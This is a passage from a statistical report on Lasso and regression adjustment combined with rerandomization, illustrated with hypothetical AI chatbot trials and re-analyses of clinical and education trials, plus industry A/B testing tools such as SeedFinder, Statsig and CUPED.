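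Among p covariates, the largest imbalance is typically of order √(log p / n). The Lasso's error in each relevant covariate's coefficient is about as large as the penalty, which is also of order √(log p / n), so the errors across s relevant covariates add up to about s√(log p / n). Multiplying this total by the largest imbalance gives (s log p)/n, which is about how far the errors can shift the estimated treatment effect. The standard error is of order 1/√n, so the shift is small relative to the standard error only if (s log p)/√n is small.

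With natural logarithms, the ratio takes these values:

| Trial | Covariates p | Relevant covariates s | (s log p)/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 users | 300 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 users | 300 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 users, with all products of two covariates | 45,150 | 10 | 1.69 |
| 1,000,000 users | 300 | 10 | 0.06 |
| PAC-man, 1,013 patients | 1,172 | 16 | 3.55 |

Irrelevant covariates raise the ratio only a little. Adding all the pairwise products makes the list of covariates 150 times longer but less than doubles the ratio. Relevant covariates raise it more, because the ratio is proportional to their number.

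Bloniarz and colleagues themselves estimated the figure for PAC-man, the heart catheter trial. They acknowledge that it is not close to zero and that such estimates are unstable. This condition, like those on growing numbers of balancing covariates, describes a sequence of ever larger trials and provides no cutoff for a particular trial.

It is also a worst-case condition. Suppose ten uncorrelated covariates matter and a penalty of 0.07 makes each of their coefficients 0.07 too small. The largest of 300 imbalances would be around 0.095, so the bound on the shift is 0.7 × 0.095, or about 0.07, which is more than two standard errors. The shift reaches this bound only if all ten covariates have the largest imbalance and all ten errors push the estimate in the same direction. If the imbalances are independent of the coefficient errors, the typical shift is only 0.007, which raises the variance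 of the estimate from 0.0006 to about 0.00065. A ratio of 0.90 is therefore less worrying than the bound suggests, though the theorem gives no guarantee at that value.

Sparsity fails more seriously if all 300 covariates contribute equally to the R² of 0.4. Each coefficient is then about 0.04, the ratio is 27, and a penalty of 0.07 gives an estimate close to the unadjusted difference in means. Bloniarz and colleagues recommend a penalty large enough to recover the unadjusted estimate when their conditions fail. The developer then loses the gain in precision but keeps a valid estimate.

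### The variance and the confidence interval

Under these conditions, the Lasso-adjusted estimate is normally distributed around τ in large samples. Its variance is Neyman's formula with the residuals in place of the outcomes:

S²ₑ₁/n₁ + S²ₑ₀/n₀ − S²ₑ₁₋ₑ₀/n.

The last term is the variance of the individual effects that the covariates do not predict. It cannot be estimated, for the same reason as before, so Bloniarz and colleagues leave it out, which makes the interval conservative, though less so than Neyman's. If a warning banner helps heavy users more than light users, the separate regressions account for that difference, and only the remaining variation in the effects makes the interval too wide.

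The estimate of the residual variance must also account for the number of covariates the Lasso selected. In the treated arm, the analyst divides the sum of squared residuals by n₁ minus the number of selected covariates minus 1. Dividing by n₁ alone gives the same answer in very large trials, but in simulations by Bloniarz and colleagues, it produced 95% intervals that covered the true effect as little as 80% of the time.

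Adjustment cannot increase the large-sample variance if β₁ and β₀ are the least-squares coefficients for the same set of covariates. This guarantee does not hold if the arms adjust for different covariates. Suppose the reliance score with the intervention rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of weekly hours and falls by 0.2 for each standard deviation of account age. Without the intervention, it falls by 0.2 with hours and rises by 0.3 with account age.

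When the two arms are the same size, the right correction uses the average of their coefficients, which is 0.05 for each covariate. If each arm keeps only its larger coefficient, both averages become 0.15. The correction is then three times as large as it should be, and it leaves an error twice as large as the one it was meant to remove. The example requires an intervention that reverses both relationships, and even then the variance of the estimate rises by only about 1.5% if the two covariates are uncorrelated.

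The two Lassos will often select different covariates by chance. This is harmless under the theorem's conditions, because the coefficients they miss are small. Bloniarz and colleagues suggest choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates by comparing the widths of their confidence intervals, and a developer should write this rule into the analysis plan. Another option is to refit both regressions by least squares on every covariate that either Lasso selected, so that both arms adjust for the same set.

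### Lasso after blocking or rerandomization

Zhu and colleagues extended these results to trials that use blocking, rerandomization or both. They follow advice they attribute to Rubin: "Block what you can and rerandomize what you cannot." A developer might form blocks by country and subscription plan, randomize within each block, and redraw the whole assignment until a few continuous covariates are also balanced.

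The blocks can be few and large or many and small, and a block can have only one treated user or only one control user. The share of users treated can also differ between blocks. This helps a developer who wants to give a new model to only a small fraction of users in one country but to half of those in another.

Zhu and colleagues choose the adjustment coefficients to minimize the variance of the estimate directly. With a single block, their coefficients have the same target as those of Bloniarz and colleagues, a weighted average of β₁ and β₀. They assume that one common set of relevant covariates serves both arms, and their other conditions are similar to those above. Four theorems follow:

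1. After blocking, the Lasso-adjusted estimate is normal in large samples, and its variance is no larger than that of the unadjusted estimate.
2. The usual variance estimate is conservative, yet no larger in the limit than the one for the unadjusted estimate.
3. After blocking and rerandomization together, the adjusted estimate has the same normal distribution as after blocking alone.
4. Its variance estimate remains conservative after rerandomization, so the analyst can use the same interval.

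The theorems cover rerandomization without blocks as the special case of a single block. They imply that

variance with Lasso ≤ variance with rerandomization alone ≤ variance with neither.

The theorems hold for a fixed list of balancing covariates and a fixed maximum Mahalanobis distance, so they don't cover a rerandomization rule that becomes stricter as the trial grows.

If reliance rises steeply only above 20 hours a week, a straight line will fit badly, but the theorems still hold. The poor fit makes the residuals larger and the interval wider, but the interval is still valid in large samples. Penalized logistic regression is a more natural model for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a harm occurred, but Zhu and colleagues leave it to later work.

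### Why the gains do not add up

The third theorem means that rerandomization adds no large-sample precision to an estimate that already adjusts for the balancing covariates. Li and Ding (2020) had shown this for ordinary regression, and Zhu and colleagues extended it to the Lasso. Of the two parts of the error described earlier, rerandomization shrinks only the part that covariate imbalance predicts. Regression adjustment estimates this part and subtracts it, however large it is. The remaining part is uncorrelated with the imbalances and, in large samples, jointly normal with them. It is therefore independent of them, so selecting assignments by their imbalance does not change it.

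By the same reasoning, rerandomization and ordinary regression on the same covariates become equivalent as the maximum allowed imbalance approaches zero. Rerandomization prevents the error that the covariates predict, while regression removes it afterwards.

The overlap disappears if the analysis omits the balancing covariates. For the running example, the table gives the estimate's variance as a share of its original value. It assumes a large trial, a Lasso that captures everything the covariates can predict, and five balancing covariates that are uncorrelated with the other 295.

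| Estimate | Complete randomization | Rerandomization on five covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 100% | 71% |
| Lasso on all 300 covariates | 60% | 60% |
| Lasso on the other 295 only | 90% | 61% |

Rerandomization therefore protects against the Lasso dropping an important balancing covariate, because the design has already removed almost all of the error that this covariate would have caused. However, the standard interval does not reflect this protection. In the bottom row, the interval would be based on a variance of 90% when the true figure is 61%, making it about a fifth wider than necessary. A narrower interval would have to use the mixture of a normal and a truncated normal variable that applies to the difference in means after rerandomization.

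Rerandomization can fail to make up for a covariate that the analysis omits when covariates are correlated. Suppose that the developer strictly balances weekly hours, which have a coefficient of 0.5 and account for 25% of the variance in the reliance score. The analysis then omits hours but includes the number of messages, which has a correlation of 0.8 with hours and no effect of its own.

The regression gives messages a coefficient of 0.4 because they are a proxy for hours. But the arms no longer differ in hours, so any remaining difference in messages is unrelated to reliance. The adjustment still subtracts 0.4 times that difference, which raises the variance from 75% of its original value to about 81%. Under complete randomization, the same adjustment would have lowered the variance from 100% to 84%.

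Zhu and colleagues therefore advise giving the Lasso all the balancing covariates. The Lasso may still drop some of them, so a developer could also exempt them from the penalty to keep them all in the regression. With only five balancing covariates, this has almost no downside.

Ribeiro Junior and Branson emphasize that the equivalence is a large-sample result and concerns only precision, not other benefits such as protection against p-hacking. In a real trial, the estimated coefficients have errors. The formula multiplies these errors by the imbalances, so they do less harm when the imbalances are smaller. In the earlier calculation, shrinking ten coefficients by 0.07 raised the variance of the estimate from 0.0006 to about 0.00065. If the developer had balanced five of those ten covariates in advance, the variance would be about 0.000625. Rerandomization would remove half of the increase,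 or 4% of the variance. This advantage fades in larger trials because they permit a smaller penalty.

### Ordinary regression with corrections

With 4,000 users, the analyst could also use ordinary regression on all 300 covariates, which by Cox's formula would reduce the variance by about 35%. The Lasso in the calculation above, with ten relevant covariates and a penalty of 0.07, achieves about the same reduction. It comes closer to 40% only if the analyst re-estimates the selected coefficients without a penalty. The Lasso has a clear advantage when there are more covariates than users in an arm, or nearly as many.

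Ordinary regression does not need sparsity, so it also suits a trial in which many covariates matter a little. Its problem is again the product of imbalances and coefficient errors, now summed over all *p* covariates. Because both come from the same assignment, the products do not cancel and the estimate becomes biased. Song (2026), in *Design-Based Finite-Sample Analysis for Regression Adjustment*, summarizes how many covariates the theory allows if no user's covariates are too extreme:

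| Method | Covariates must grow more slowly than | Value for 4,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression in each arm | n^(1/2) | 63 |
| With a bias correction (Lei and Ding, 2021) | n^(2/3) | 252 |
| With cross-fitting (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) | n^(3/4) | 503 |

A bias correction estimates the sum of these products and subtracts it. Cross-fitting estimates the coefficients from some users and applies them to the rest, which largely separates the coefficient errors from the imbalances they multiply. In 2025, Song developed further corrections that raise the exponent towards 1.

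The theory again concerns growth rates, so the values for 4,000 users are not limits. But they suggest that a developer with 300 covariates should at least correct for bias, or use cross-fitting, before relying on ordinary regression. None of these methods could handle the 300 covariates plus all their pairwise products, 45,150 in total.

### Machine learning after rerandomization

A linear adjustment misses curved relationships and interactions unless the analyst includes terms for them. Machine learning methods such as random forests can capture them without such terms. In the usual approach, the analyst trains a model to predict each user's outcome with and without the intervention, averages the difference between the two predictions over all users, and corrects the result for the average prediction error in each arm.

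A flexible model can overfit the users it was trained on, which makes its errors look too small. To prevent this, the analyst can again use cross-fitting, for example by dividing the users into five groups and predicting the outcomes in each group with a model trained on the other four.

Rerandomization complicates the theory, because rejecting unbalanced assignments makes one user's assignment depend on everyone else's. Wang and Li (2024), in *Asymptotic inference with flexible covariate adjustment under rerandomization and stratified rerandomization*, solved this problem. (They are Bingkai Wang and Fan Li, a different pair from the Wang and Li of the previous section.)

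They proved that a broad class of estimators remains consistent after rerandomization if it is consistent when independent coin flips assign treatment. The class includes logistic regression, mixed-effects models and methods that allow for missing outcomes. In general, the error again combines a normal and a truncated normal part. If the analysis adjusts appropriately for the balancing covariates, the truncated part disappears and the analyst can compute the confidence interval as if there had been no rerandomization.

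Wang and Li show that an estimate using machine learning methods still reaches the best possible large-sample precision after rerandomization, provided that the model includes the balancing covariates. Rerandomization adds no regularity assumptions to those the methods already need. Wang and Li's theory also covers effects on other scales, such as the risk ratio, which may be easier to interpret when the outcome is a harm.

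This flexibility depends on Wang and Li's assumption that the users are independent random draws from a larger population, whereas the design-based theorems for the Lasso treat the users as fixed. Users who volunteer for a trial are rarely a random sample of all users, so a developer would have to defend the random-sampling assumption. Reaching the best possible precision also requires a model that learns the relationship well, which may be difficult with 2,000 users in an arm.

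### Intervals that do not rely on large samples

All the intervals so far are approximations that become accurate as the trial grows. Song instead derives an interval for complete randomization that is valid at any sample size, even with more covariates than users. It requires neither sparsity nor a correct model.

The derivation asks how much the estimate would change if one treated user and one control user swapped places. Song imagines revealing the treated users one at a time and tracks how the expected value of the estimate moves at each step. With probability at least 1 − α, the error of the estimate is no larger than

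√(2V log(2/α)) + (R/3) log(2/α) + B,

where V adds up the variances of the steps, R is the largest possible step, and B is a bound on the bias.

In ordinary regression, the effect of adding or removing a user depends on the size of that user's residual and on their leverage, which measures how strongly their covariates let them influence the result. Adjustment therefore helps when the covariates shrink the residuals without giving a few users high leverage. This is another reason to transform or trim extreme values in usage logs.

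A developer cannot yet use the interval, because V, R and B depend on both potential outcomes of every user, and only one of these is observed per user in a trial. Song identifies which parts of the formulas are observable, but leaves both an interval that uses only observed data and an extension to rerandomization to future work.

The interval is also wide. Even if V equalled the true variance and the other two terms were zero, a 95% interval would extend 2.7 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. In Song's experiments with regression adjustment, which used the unknown quantities, the intervals were more than twice as wide as the actual spread of the estimates. The work therefore helps explain when adjustment is reliable, but it does not replace the approximate intervals.

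### Users who affect one another

Every result above assumes that one user's assignment does not affect another's outcome. A banner that changes how a person uses a chatbot at work may also change what their colleagues do. Standard regression adjustment can then make the estimate less precise, even with separate coefficients in each arm.

*Rerandomization and high-dimensional adjustment with assignment-dependent auxiliary variables under network interference* (Zhang, Wei and Liu, 2026) extends both rerandomization and the Lasso to this situation. It places the users in a network of known contacts and classifies each user by their own assignment and their contacts' assignments. A simple version has four classes, based on whether the user has the banner and whether at least one contact has it. The analyst can then estimate a direct effect of having the banner and a spillover effect of having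 at least one contact who has it, weighting each user by the inverse of the probability of being in their class.

Some useful predictors depend on the assignment itself, such as the share of a user's contacts who have the banner. This share is necessarily higher among users with at least one treated contact than among users with none. Requiring the two groups to have equal shares would work against a difference that the design creates, so Zhang and colleagues calculate the difference expected from the randomization and reject assignments that deviate too far from it. The Lasso adjustment likewise corrects only for deviations from the expected difference.

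Their main conclusion matches the one for independent users. If the Lasso receives all the balancing variables, rerandomization does not change the large-sample distribution of the adjusted estimate, although it may still help in smaller trials. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The developer knows the network, and it does not change during the trial.
- The trial assigns each user independently, and every user has a reasonable chance of ending up in each class.
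- A user's class depends only on assignments within a fixed distance in the network, and the influence of more distant users on outcomes and predictors fades with distance.
- The number of users within a given distance does not grow too quickly.
- Outcomes and predictors are bounded, and only a few predictors matter.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that the last assumption holds in practice, because many predictors may have small but real effects. They warn that the Lasso's penalty would then bias the estimate and invalidate the interval, and they suggest developing a version that corrects this bias in future work. The usual variance estimate for networks is also not always conservative and may need further adjustment.

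Observing the network may be the hardest requirement for a chatbot developer to meet, because the developer can see who shares a workspace but not who sends screenshots to a friend.

The method also answers too narrow a question for a developer planning a launch, who needs to know what would happen if everyone had the banner instead of no one. With coin-flip assignment, the chance that a user and all ten of their contacts have the banner is only 1 in 2,048. If all 4,000 users had ten contacts, about two would be in that position. Zhang and colleagues note that their kind of weighting can be inefficient for estimating such overall effects, and they leave better methods to later work.

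## Simulations and re-analyses of earlier trials

The theorems imply that in a large trial, rerandomization adds no precision to an estimate that already adjusts for the balancing covariates, but they do not establish how large the trial must be. Statisticians have studied smaller trials through simulations and re-analyses. In a simulation, they invent both potential outcomes for every unit, so they know the true effect and can redraw the assignment thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. In a re-analysis, they apply the methods to data from a real trial, where the outcomes are realistic but there is only one assignment and the true effect is unknown.

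### A simulation with 400 covariates

Zhu and colleagues simulated trials with 300 or 600 units and 400 normally distributed covariates, ten of which affect the outcome. Consecutive covariates have a correlation of 0.6. The ten coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and differ between the arms, so the intervention affects some units more than others. The covariates account for about five sixths of the outcome's variance.

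The simulations balanced five of the ten relevant covariates with an acceptance probability of 0.001, chose the Lasso penalty by cross-validation, and repeated the assignment 1,000 times. For 300 units without blocks, the table gives the standard deviation of the estimate, the average length of the 95% confidence interval (both multiplied by 100), and the share of intervals that contained the true effect.

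| Method | Standard deviation | Interval length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.7 | 130.5 | 96.6% |
| Rerandomization | 22.7 | 98.2 | 97.1% |
| Lasso | 11.5 | 66.9 | 99.6% |
| Both | 10.6 | 67.0 | 100.0% |

Rerandomization alone reduced the variance of the estimate by 45%, the Lasso alone by 86%, and the two together by 88%. Adding rerandomization to the Lasso removed about 15% of the remaining variance. With 600 units, it lowered the standard deviation from 7.7 to 7.2, a 13% reduction in variance. Both differences are only about twice the simulation's random error, so the size of this extra gain is uncertain.

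A developer would not see the extra gain in the reported result, because the interval is about 67 long with or without rerandomization. Its formula uses only the residuals, not the balance between the arms. The interval is also far too wide. If the estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.6, a length of about 42 would be enough for 95% coverage.

Most of the unnecessary width comes from the variation in individual effects, which Neyman's variance estimate cannot subtract. Going by the average interval lengths, the estimated variance exceeds the true one by about 0.016 both with and without the Lasso. This excess is small compared with the true variance of 0.094 without the Lasso, but it more than doubles the true variance of 0.013 with it. If a warning banner affected all users about equally, the interval would be shorter and its coverage closer to 95%, and rerandomization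 could help by keeping the coverage from falling below that level.

All five balancing covariates in the simulation were among the ten that mattered, which favors rerandomization. Someone who picked five of the 400 covariates at random would most likely pick none of the ten. A developer could do much better, but would probably not pick five that all matter.

### Blocks and unequal arms

Zhu and colleagues also simulated eight designs with blocks. These had a few large blocks, many small ones, a mixture of the two, or blocks of three, and the share of treated units was equal or unequal across blocks. Across all designs and both trial sizes, the Lasso alone reduced the standard deviation of the estimate by 43% to 67%.

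The gain from adding rerandomization was largest in the blocks of three, which had two treated units and one control unit. The standard deviation fell from 14.5 to 9.4 in the trial with 300 units and from 7.1 to 4.6 in the trial with 600. At both sizes, rerandomization removed about 58% of the variance that remained after Lasso adjustment. But the intervals again stayed the same length, at about 60 in the smaller trial and 34 in the larger one, and their coverage rose to 100%.

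A likely reason for the larger gain is that small blocks provide less information for the regression. The analysis compares units only within their block, and a block of three has a single control unit. The Lasso coefficients therefore have larger errors, which affect the estimated treatment effect less if the covariates are already balanced.

Unequal treated shares had a similar effect. In the larger blocks, rerandomization reduced the standard deviation of the Lasso estimate by 16–20% at both trial sizes when the shares were unequal. When they were equal, the reduction shrank from 13–20% with 300 units to 7–10% with 600. A developer would have unequal shares if it released a new model to a tenth of the users in one country and half of those in another. Each design used a single set of invented outcomes, so some of the differences between designs may be due to chance.

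Zhang and colleagues simulated a network of 753 units that affect one another, with 451 covariates. They report that their versions of rerandomization and adjustment made the estimates more precise there too.

### From 100 to 10,000 units

Ribeiro Junior and Branson looked at a wider range of trial sizes and at other methods of adjustment. They simulated trials with 100 to 10,000 units, arms of equal size, and ten covariates with pairwise correlations of 0.7. The intervention raised every unit's outcome by 1. In a linear setting, the outcome was the sum of the covariates plus a little noise, which gave an R² of about 0.95. In a curved setting, R² was only about 0.35, close to the 0.4 in the reliance score example. They rerandomized with an acceptance probability of 0.01 and drew 1,000 assignments for each design.

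The difference in means behaved as the large-sample formula predicts, even with 100 units. The formula implies that rerandomizing on all ten covariates removes about three quarters of the estimator's variance in the linear setting and a little over a quarter in the curved one.

Rerandomization did not improve ordinary regression at any trial size when the regression included all the balancing covariates. This result probably differs from that of the Lasso simulation because of the number of covariates. With only ten, even 50 units per arm are enough to estimate the coefficients well, so rerandomization can prevent little further error.

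Rerandomization made adjustment with a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees, more precise. The gain was largest in small trials with linear outcomes, shrank as trials grew, and was much smaller when outcomes were nonlinear. Adjustment with neural networks also benefited, apparently because the networks had not learned the relationship between covariates and outcomes well. These results suggest that rerandomization mainly helps when adjustment misses part of what the balancing covariates could predict.

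The same thing happens when the analyst cannot use all the balancing covariates. In one version of the simulations, the experimenter balanced all ten, but the regression included only six. The large-sample formula implies that rerandomization then reduces the variance of the regression estimate by about 30% in the linear setting, and the simulations agreed with the formula. A developer could face this situation if it had to delete some user data after assignment for privacy reasons.

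Ribeiro Junior and Branson tested stepwise selection, which adds or removes covariates one at a time, but not the Lasso. In the linear setting with ten covariates, every method that used stepwise selection gained from rerandomization in small trials. In the curved setting, only the neural network gained. The result in the linear setting supports the idea that rerandomization protects against selecting the wrong covariates, but stepwise selection and the Lasso make different mistakes.

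They also repeated the linear simulations with 100 covariates. With that many covariates in the balance rule, an acceptance probability of 0.01 achieves only about a third of the possible gain. Although all the adjusted estimates were unstable in small trials, the random forest still benefited. The regression intervals covered the true effect too rarely, and the random forest intervals were too wide. Neither problem would necessarily affect a developer with 4,000 users and five balancing covariates.

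A smaller problem is that, in the linear setting with ten covariates, the confidence interval for the difference in means covered the true effect slightly less often than it should when the experimenter had balanced only six of them. The intervention affected every unit equally, so there was no variation in individual effects to make the interval conservative. A developer who rerandomizes and reports only the unadjusted estimate should not assume that its interval is always conservative.

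### Agreement between estimates

Ribeiro Junior and Branson also measured coherence, their term for how close different estimates of the same effect are to one another. For each pair of methods, they calculated the ratio of the average squared difference between the two estimates with rerandomization to that without it. Large-sample theory covers only one pair, the difference in means and a regression on all the balancing covariates. For this pair the ratio equals v, which is about 0.21 for ten covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.01. The simulations matched this value, so rerandomization reduced the typical gap between the two estimates to a little less than half.

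In the linear setting, the other pairs also agreed more closely after rerandomization, including those with a random forest. The improvement was smaller in the curved setting, where the random forest picked up relationships that the other two methods missed.

In the example, the unadjusted estimate of the effect on reliance would typically differ from an ideal Lasso estimate by about 0.02 under complete randomization and by about 0.01 after rerandomization on the five covariates. Readers who distrust a complicated adjustment could then see that it changes the result less. However, even estimates that agree closely can share an error caused by imbalance in an unmeasured covariate.

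### The PAC-man trial

PAC-man, the British trial of a heart catheter, had 506 treated patients and 507 controls. Bloniarz and colleagues re-analysed its effect on quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in full health as 1 and a death in hospital as 0. The trial recorded 59 covariates for each patient, and adding squares and products of these brought the total to 1,172, more than the number of patients.

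| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Covariates used (treated, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | −0.13 | −0.69 to 0.43 | none |
| Ordinary regression | −0.31 | −0.77 to 0.14 | 59, 59 |
| Lasso | −0.33 | −0.77 to 0.12 | 24, 8 |
| Lasso, then ordinary regression | −0.36 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 4, 5 |

All three adjustments accounted for the fact that control patients had a higher predicted risk of death and were slightly older. They made the estimated effect of the catheter less favorable and shortened the interval by about 20%, but every interval still contained zero.

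The Lasso did barely better than ordinary regression on the original 59 covariates, so the 1,113 extra terms contributed little to precision. It selected mainly age, the predicted risk of death, and their squares and products. An earlier analysis divided the patients into four groups by predicted risk and obtained an estimate of −0.27. The Lasso's main advantage in this trial was that it automatically found a short list of useful covariates. A developer that already has a good risk score for its users may get most of the benefit from that score alone.

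One trial cannot show how much the estimate would vary over repeated assignments. Bloniarz and colleagues filled in each patient's missing outcome with that of a similar patient from the other arm and redrew the assignment 25,000 times. The standard deviation of the estimate was 0.20 without adjustment, 0.18 with ordinary regression and 0.17 with the Lasso. Adjustment shortened the confidence intervals by only about 10%, half the reduction in the real trial. The intervals covered the true effect 99% of the time.

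In simulations with 250 units, where the outcomes were nonlinear in the covariates and depended partly on hidden ones, some of the Lasso intervals were too short, and their coverage fell as low as 92%. The Lasso reduced the standard deviation of the estimate by 15% to 31% but shortened the intervals by 26% to 37%. Part of this discrepancy is harmless, because the unadjusted intervals were wider than necessary. With 1,000 units, almost all the intervals were conservative. A developer who tests a safeguard on 250 client companies should therefore be more careful with a Lasso interval than one who tests it on 4,000 users.

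### Opportunity Knocks

Opportunity Knocks was a trial of awards for academic achievement among college students. The experimenters sorted the students into eight blocks by sex and high-school grades, and offered the awards to about 25 students in each. Zhu and colleagues re-analysed 506 students' grades from the end of the fall semester. They expanded the 23 original covariates to 253 by adding squares and products.

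Without adjustment, the estimated effect of the awards on grade point average was 0.032, with an interval from −0.099 to 0.163. With the Lasso, the estimate was 0.038, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.146, which is 18% shorter but still contains zero. The Lasso selected only two covariates, the previous year's grade average and the product of that average and a correct answer to a question about the scholarship formula.

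To study rerandomization, Zhu and colleagues needed both potential outcomes for every student. They fitted one Lasso to the treated students and another to the controls, used these models to predict each student's missing outcome, and redrew the assignment 1,000 times. Half of the potential outcomes in this dataset therefore come from sparse, Lasso-fitted linear models. This favours the Lasso, since real students' outcomes would deviate from these models in ways the Lasso could not predict.

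The standard deviation of the estimate (again multiplied by 100) was 4.61 with neither method, 4.38 with rerandomization, 3.42 with the Lasso and 3.21 with both. Rerandomization reduced it by only 5% without the Lasso and 6% with it, and again had almost no effect on the length of the Lasso interval. The choice of balancing covariates helps explain this small gain. Zhu and colleagues balanced age, high-school grades and the answers to two questions about the scholarship formula. The blocks already accounted for high-school grades, and they did not balance the previous year's average, which was the best predictor according to the Lasso. A developer who balanced account age and country but not last month's reliance score would make the same mistake.

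They also applied the Lasso to survey data on 751 Americans, to estimate the effect of eating a lot of fish on the level of cadmium in the blood. This was not a randomized trial, but they matched similar people and analysed the matched groups as blocks. The Lasso selected 16 of 390 covariates and shortened the interval by 8%. In a semi-synthetic version of these data, it reduced the standard deviation from 4.31 to 3.68, or by about 15%. (Their text gives 32%, which does not match these figures.)

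### The likely gain in an AI trial

The gains were much smaller in the real datasets than in the simulation with 400 covariates. The last column of the table shows how many units a trial would need to get an equally short interval without the Lasso.

| Data | Units | Covariates | Interval shorter by | Units needed without the Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without blocks | 300 | 400 | 49% | 1,140 |
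| PAC-man | 1,013 | 1,172 | 20% | 1,600 |
| Opportunity Knocks | 506 | 253 | 18% | 750 |
| Fish consumption | 751 | 390 | 8% | 890 |

An R² of 0.4, as in the example, would shorten the interval by at most 23%. The two real trials came close to this reduction, so the assumed R² is optimistic but plausible for a continuous outcome with a good predictor. In Opportunity Knocks, the predictor was an earlier measurement of the outcome. A chatbot developer can expect a similar gain from last month's reliance score if the trial enrols existing users. New accounts have no earlier score, so the gain could be closer to that in the fish data, or smaller.

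Neither trial used rerandomization, so the evidence for combining it with the Lasso comes only from simulated or partly simulated outcomes. These outcomes were continuous, and in the main simulation the signal was strong and concentrated in ten covariates. The covariates were also normally distributed, but usage data often aren't.

Before running the Lasso on the PAC-man data, Bloniarz and colleagues removed yes-or-no covariates that were true of fewer than 20 patients, about 2% of the total. This is sensible for a common outcome, because such covariates can make the regression unstable and can explain only a little of the variance. In a chatbot trial, the same rule would remove covariates for rare conversation topics such as self-harm, which may be among the few useful predictors of a rare harm.

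A developer can test the methods on its own data before the trial begins. It could take 4,000 users who received no intervention, use last month's reliance scores as the outcome and data from the month before as covariates, and divide the users into two imaginary arms. Since no user received the intervention, both potential outcomes equal the recorded score and the true effect is zero. The developer could redraw the arms 1,000 times with each method and compare the spread of the estimates and the coverage of the intervals. This would require no model to fill in missing outcomes, so it would not favour the Lasso the way the semi-synthetic data do. However, it could not show how wide the intervals become when an intervention helps some users and harms others.

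## Experiments on users of online products and AI systems

Some technology companies already use rerandomization in experiments on live users. They try several splits of their users into arms, compare the arms on earlier data, much as in the check just described, and run the real experiment with the most balanced split.

### How SeedFinder chooses a split

Microsoft's tool for this is SeedFinder. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* explains that the company's A/B tests, as the industry calls randomized trials on users, normally assign people with a hash function and a seed. The platform joins each user's ID to the seed, a short piece of text or a number, and the hash function turns the result into what looks like a random number. That number determines the user's arm, so a new seed reshuffles everyone. Patotski and Knoblich, in *Retrospective AA and Seedfinder in Mangrove*,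 an internal design note, describe the procedure:

1. Take data on the users from before the experiment, typically from the last seven days.
2. Assign the users to imaginary arms with each of 200 seeds.
3. Compute a chosen set of metrics, such as sessions per user, in every imaginary arm.
4. Run the experiment with the seed that comes closest to an A/A result, meaning the result of comparing two groups that use the same product.

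For the last step, Microsoft publicly recommends choosing the seed with the fewest statistically significant differences. This is a fairly weak balance rule because it treats a gap of 1.9 standard errors the same as no gap. With 20 unrelated metrics, a random split has a 36% chance of showing no significant difference at the 5% level, so about 72 of the 200 seeds would tie for first. Picking one of these at random would reduce the variance of each metric's imbalance by only 24%. Picking the seed with the smallest Mahalanobis distance would reduce it by roughly two thirds.

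Statsig, which sells experimentation software, has offered a similar feature since May 2024 (Madhusudanan, 2024, *Stratified Sampling*). According to Statsig's *Stratified Sampling*, the software tries 100 seeds by default and balances one metric, or one attribute such as the size of a customer's account. In the company's simulations, this cut the variance of the results by around 50%. The best of 100 splits balances a single metric almost perfectly, so the variance should fall by a share close to R², the share of the metric's later variance that its past values explain. The 50% reduction therefore suggests that R² was about 0.5 in the simulations.

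Statsig recommends the feature for small experiments and for experiments where a few heavy users account for much of a metric. It says that a random split usually balances the groups in large populations. The imbalance shrinks no faster than the confidence interval, but large trials need balancing less because their estimates are already precise and no single account can dominate the result.

At least one large AI developer has access to this tool. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced that the company was buying Statsig, whose platform it already used for A/B tests. OpenAI did not mention whether it balances its experiments this way.

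### Which splits a test should compare

After a search for the best seed, an ordinary t-test overstates the uncertainty. Suppose a developer keeps the best of 200 splits by Mahalanobis distance on the five covariates in the running example, which explain 30% of the variance in the reliance score. The search removes about 93% of the variance of the imbalance, so the true standard error is 15% smaller than the one the t-test uses. If the intervention had no effect, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive only about 2% of the time. It would also miss more real effects than a test with the correct standard error. Statsig accepts this and keeps the standard t-test so that its results stay comparable across methods.

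A randomization test avoids the problem if it compares the observed result only with splits that the design could have produced. Goldstein, Jerzak and colleagues (2025), in *fastrerandomize*, present software for the version of rerandomization that sets a ceiling on imbalance. It draws many assignments, discards those above the ceiling and computes

p = (1/A) Σ 1{|T(Wₘ)| ≥ |T(W_obs)|}.

Here A is the number of accepted assignments, Wₘ is one of them, W_obs is the assignment used in the trial, and T is the difference in means calculated from the recorded outcomes under a given assignment. The sum counts the accepted assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

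SeedFinder has no ceiling on imbalance, so the analyst has to repeat the whole search. Each repetition draws 200 new seeds, keeps the best one by the same rule and computes the difference in means for that split. A thousand repetitions require 200,000 splits, which are easy to compute for 4,000 users. Comparing the observed result with the 199 rejected seeds would be wrong because those splits are less balanced and produce larger differences by chance, which would make a real effect look less unusual.

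The analyst also needs a record of the rule, the metrics and the earlier data. Storing a split takes little space, because a seed is enough to recreate it. Goldstein and colleagues' software uses the same method and stores two numbers per assignment instead of one entry for every user.

### Adjusting for earlier behaviour

Microsoft advises experimenters to combine SeedFinder with an adjustment called CUPED, which stands for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* describes it as replacing a metric with another that has the same expected value but a smaller variance. In its simplest form, the new metric for user *i* is

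Yᵢ′ = Yᵢ − θ(Xᵢ − X̄), with θ = cov(Y, X)/var(X),

where Yᵢ is the user's outcome and Xᵢ is the same quantity before the experiment. This is regression adjustment with one covariate, and it reduces the variance by the squared correlation between X and Y. If last month's reliance score had a correlation of 0.55 with this month's, CUPED would remove 30% of the variance.

Microsoft suggests using one to two weeks of data from before the experiment. A shorter period misses too many users, while a longer one includes older behaviour that predicts the outcome less well.

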